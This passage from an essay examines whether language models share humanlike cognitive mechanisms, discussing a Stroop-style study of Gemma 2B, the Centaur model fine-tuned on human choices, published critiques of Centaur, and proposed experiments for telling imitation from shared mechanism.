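These effects are less obvious than fluent conversation, and psychologists know something about what causes them in people. Sripada infers that similar mechanisms cause them in models. This is plausible for reading, because both people and models take in a sentence one word at a time and can settle on an interpretation too early. It is more doubtful for lists, because a person forgets the middle of a list, while a model still has access to the whole list when it answers. A similar pattern of recall could therefore have a different cause.

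Sripada's best evidence is a study from his own lab of a small model, Gemma 2B, which had learned only to predict text. The experiment resembles the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The researchers told the model that a crayon was red and had it complete a sentence about the crayon's color, so "red" was the automatic answer. In some trials, they added a rule to swap red and blue.

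The team found separate paths through the network for the automatic answer and for the rule that opposed it. Training that strengthened the automatic habit changed the model's behavior in the way it would change a person's. Making the rule very long, which would also overload a person, weakened the model's use of it but hurt performance only when the rule and the habit conflicted.

This is stronger evidence than a list of similar errors, because the researchers changed a suspected cause and saw the predicted effect. Sripada connects the result to dual-process theory, which contrasts fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking. In a model, facts stored in the weights correspond to fast thinking, and working out a new pattern from the prompt or writing out intermediate steps corresponds to slow thinking. He accepts that the two differ in degree, and that psychologists have tended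 to describe them with lists of adjectives instead of mechanisms. Because these descriptions are loose, a new system can fit them easily.

He also compares transformers with production systems, which psychologists have long used to model thought. A production system has a memory of the current situation and many if–then rules, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it". However, production systems can express any computation, so the comparison needs more detail before we can learn much from it about human thought in particular.

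In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic reported a workspace-like structure in language models. In workspace theories of the human mind, many specialized processes all have access to a small amount of shared information. This resemblance is in how the system is organized, so it is harder to explain as copied behavior than a familiar error would be. Very different minds could still arrive at this structure because it is useful, as may also be true of representations that group similar things together.

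Some of Cannell's readers cited dozens of studies that compare language models with brain scans. One reader replied that these studies mostly concern the parts of the brain that process language, and that people also have many other systems for thinking. A model could therefore read much as people do but plan very differently.

### Centaur as a test case

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained directly on human choices. The researchers made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, including the instructions and everything each participant saw and chose. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

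The team trained Centaur with a form of LoRA, adding weights equal to 0.15 percent of the model's size. They penalized it only for errors in predicting what people chose, so it didn't have to learn to write instructions. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing.

Their score is the average, over all the choices, of

−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.693.

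| Test | Centaur | Llama without the fine-tuning | Earlier psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options, where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

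For new people, 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the earlier models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. The gain in logical reasoning is especially interesting because Centaur had not been trained on any experiments of that kind.

The familiar task in the table is the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. A player who plans ahead values a rocket by

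value of rocket = Σ P(planet | rocket) × value of planet

If the blue planet is worth 0.2 and the red one 0.8, the rocket that goes to blue 70% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.38, and the other is worth 0.62. Suppose the first rocket goes to red and the player finds treasure there. A player who plans will switch rockets, because the other one goes to red more often, while a player who just repeats whatever led to treasure will stay with the first.

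Many people repeat rather than plan, or mix the two, which is a mistake if the goal is to maximize treasure. When Centaur played by itself, with its choices fed back to it, it produced planners, repeaters and mixtures much as a group of people does. So it reproduces both a human failing and the way people differ in it. Fine-tuning also made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting brain scans from people doing this task.

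Binz's team presents Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it leads instead toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mechanisms. The paper adds that the same approach could model data that have nothing to do with people. In economic games, Centaur predicted human players with 64 percent accuracy and an artificial player with only 35 percent, but it was trained on human data, so this doesn't show what it could have learned from artificial players.

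The most detailed critique of Centaur is *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, April 2026). It argues that explaining a machine's output by a human mechanism just because people produce the same output is an "ascription fallacy". Many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, and training rewarded Centaur only for matching the choices. This part of the critique seems right, and it doesn't depend on any new experiment.

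They also grade Centaur on the two-step task. Half the grade depends on whether its mechanisms match those in theories of human learning, a quarter on its breadth, and a quarter on how well its behavior matches people's. Centaur gets 0.96 for behavior but 0.17 for mechanisms, and 0.42 overall. It loses points because its weights don't change during the task, it doesn't explicitly calculate where the rockets lead, and its memory isn't limited to a few items as a person's is.

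The memory criterion is fair, but the other two are open to dispute. Sripada stresses that a model can learn from its prompt while its weights stay fixed, because its internal activity changes as it reads. Whether this counts as learning from feedback in the human way depends on how detailed the comparison is. Da Pelo and colleagues infer from Centaur's general design that it doesn't calculate where the rockets lead. Showing this would require examining the network, as Anthropic did when it studied addition.

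Their own experiment gave general-purpose language models a description of the task and its rewards. The best scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51, without any training on human choices. However, the description included which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, which people learn only after choosing. When the team removed that information, the scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, almost as bad as a coin flip. The team also estimated the language models' scores by repeated sampling over only 300 decisions, so the comparison with Centaur is rough. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does on equal terms. It does illustrate the critique's main point, perhaps unintentionally, because a system came close to Centaur's score with a method that no participant could have used.

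Da Pelo and colleagues' work on brain scans has a similar problem. The models generated patterns of brain activity that correlated with real ones at up to 0.93, but the prompt had included an example pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have partly reproduced it.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, provide better evidence that Centaur can predict people's choices without following the task as people do. They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A system that followed the order would have predicted human choices very badly, but Centaur still outperformed the psychological models on all four tasks. On two of them, it outperformed those models even when the researchers deleted everything except the list of past choices. People's choices evidently contain patterns,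 such as a tendency to repeat or alternate, that allow fairly good predictions from the choices alone.

Centaur's predictions were better with the original text, so it does use the text it is given. Instructing it to answer J is also a strange test, because it was trained only to predict people who had received no such instruction. It is safer to conclude that Centaur can score well without understanding instructions than to conclude, as Liu and Ding do, that it doesn't truly understand them.

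Binz and colleagues' own paper includes an example of how Centaur could be useful anyway. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated a possible rule: people count the favorable ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, in which people preferred a product with fewer favorable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers then changed the rule to a weighted mixture of counting favorable ratings and following the best expert, which fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did. Centaur's predictions had helped them improve the rule, although how it made those predictions remained unknown. The new rule is easier to understand than Centaur, but it too has been tested only against people's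 choices, so people might be deciding in some other way.

### Mistakes in both directions

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for mistakes like concluding that a model can't really add because it adds in its own way. They think competence depends on whether a method is general. A table of memorized sums would fail on new numbers, but a method that works on them counts as addition even if no person uses it. By this standard, the two paths Anthropic found are no reason to deny that the model can add, provided they work for sums it hasn't memorized.

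They also warn against taking every failure as proof that an ability is missing. One team had found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When the models were given a few examples, they did as well as people or better. A model's answer can also depend on how much processing it does first. Researchers can set how many times one experimental model repeats its internal processing before it answers. In one test, it had to fill the gap in a sentence about lamps made from glow sticks in jars, where someone needed larger jars because the (blank) were too big. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

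*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar point with human failures. People who study a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it, but nobody concludes from this that people have no memory. Language models likewise present plausible but false information as fact. The paper describes the parallel as intriguing but doesn't dismiss such failures as evidence about how a system works.

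The opposite mistake is to infer from human-sounding output that a model thinks like a human. People can also make this inference in reverse and conclude that humans think like models. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named for this biased belief, which Capraro expects to spread in two ways. People who notice that models talk like them may assume that they themselves think like models. Words such as "prompt" and "hallucination" may also become ordinary ways to describe human thought, as "pressure" and "gears" did with earlier technologies. A teacher who held this belief might accept a fluent answer as proof that a student understands. Capraro acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

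He accepts some comparisons, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The error is to treat similar language as sufficient evidence of a similar mind. Sripada mostly avoids this error because he relies on specific psychological effects and on experiments inside a model. His argument would become LLMorphism if he ignored what people have and language models lack, such as a body, emotions and a childhood.

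Anyone who relies on a model's estimates should care whether it anchors, even if it does so for an unfamiliar reason. But a remedy that works on people, such as telling them which way to adjust, may not help a model whose error has a different cause.

### Telling imitation from shared mechanism

Researchers would have to interfere with a model's processing to find out how it produces an error. If a model anchors because it stops adjusting too soon, as people do on the resource-rational account, its internal activity should contain a series of estimates that move away from the anchor, and stopping it early should leave a larger bias. A model that has only learned what people tend to answer could produce the biased number without those intermediate estimates. The experimental model that repeats its processing would suit this test, because researchers can stop it at any point without having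 to interpret what it writes.

Researchers could also look inside a model for a representation of the answer a typical person would give. If suppressing it removed the bias but left the model's arithmetic intact, the bias would probably be part of the model's knowledge about people. If the bias stayed, or if suppression also damaged ordinary estimates, the bias would more likely be part of how the model estimates. Changing the prompt to say that a calculator is answering would be an easier version of the same test, though a model might not follow the new prompt, just as Centaur did not follow the instruction to answer J.

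McCoy's method could separate the effects of wording from those of difficulty. Researchers would write the same anchoring problem in common and rare phrasings, and vary how far the anchor is from the truth. In people, the distance should affect the bias much more than the phrasing does. A model whose bias depended mainly on the phrasing would be making a different error that only looks like anchoring.

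Centaur has yet to be compared with a version of Llama fine-tuned in the same way on invented players. A computer could generate ten million choices for these players, using rules that no person follows. If the new model predicted its players as well as Centaur predicts people, a good fit would be little evidence that a system resembles what it predicts. If it did much worse, the original Llama probably already had something in common with people that made their choices easier to predict.

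In a harder test, researchers would identify a shortcut in a model, predict a mistake it should cause in a task psychologists have never studied, and give that task to people. If people made the same mistake and nobody had described it before, the model's error would be hard to explain as imitation of published experiments. The model might still have learned the shortcut from ordinary writing, so the best candidates would be networks that were never trained on text, such as the small ones that learned to decide by a single cue.
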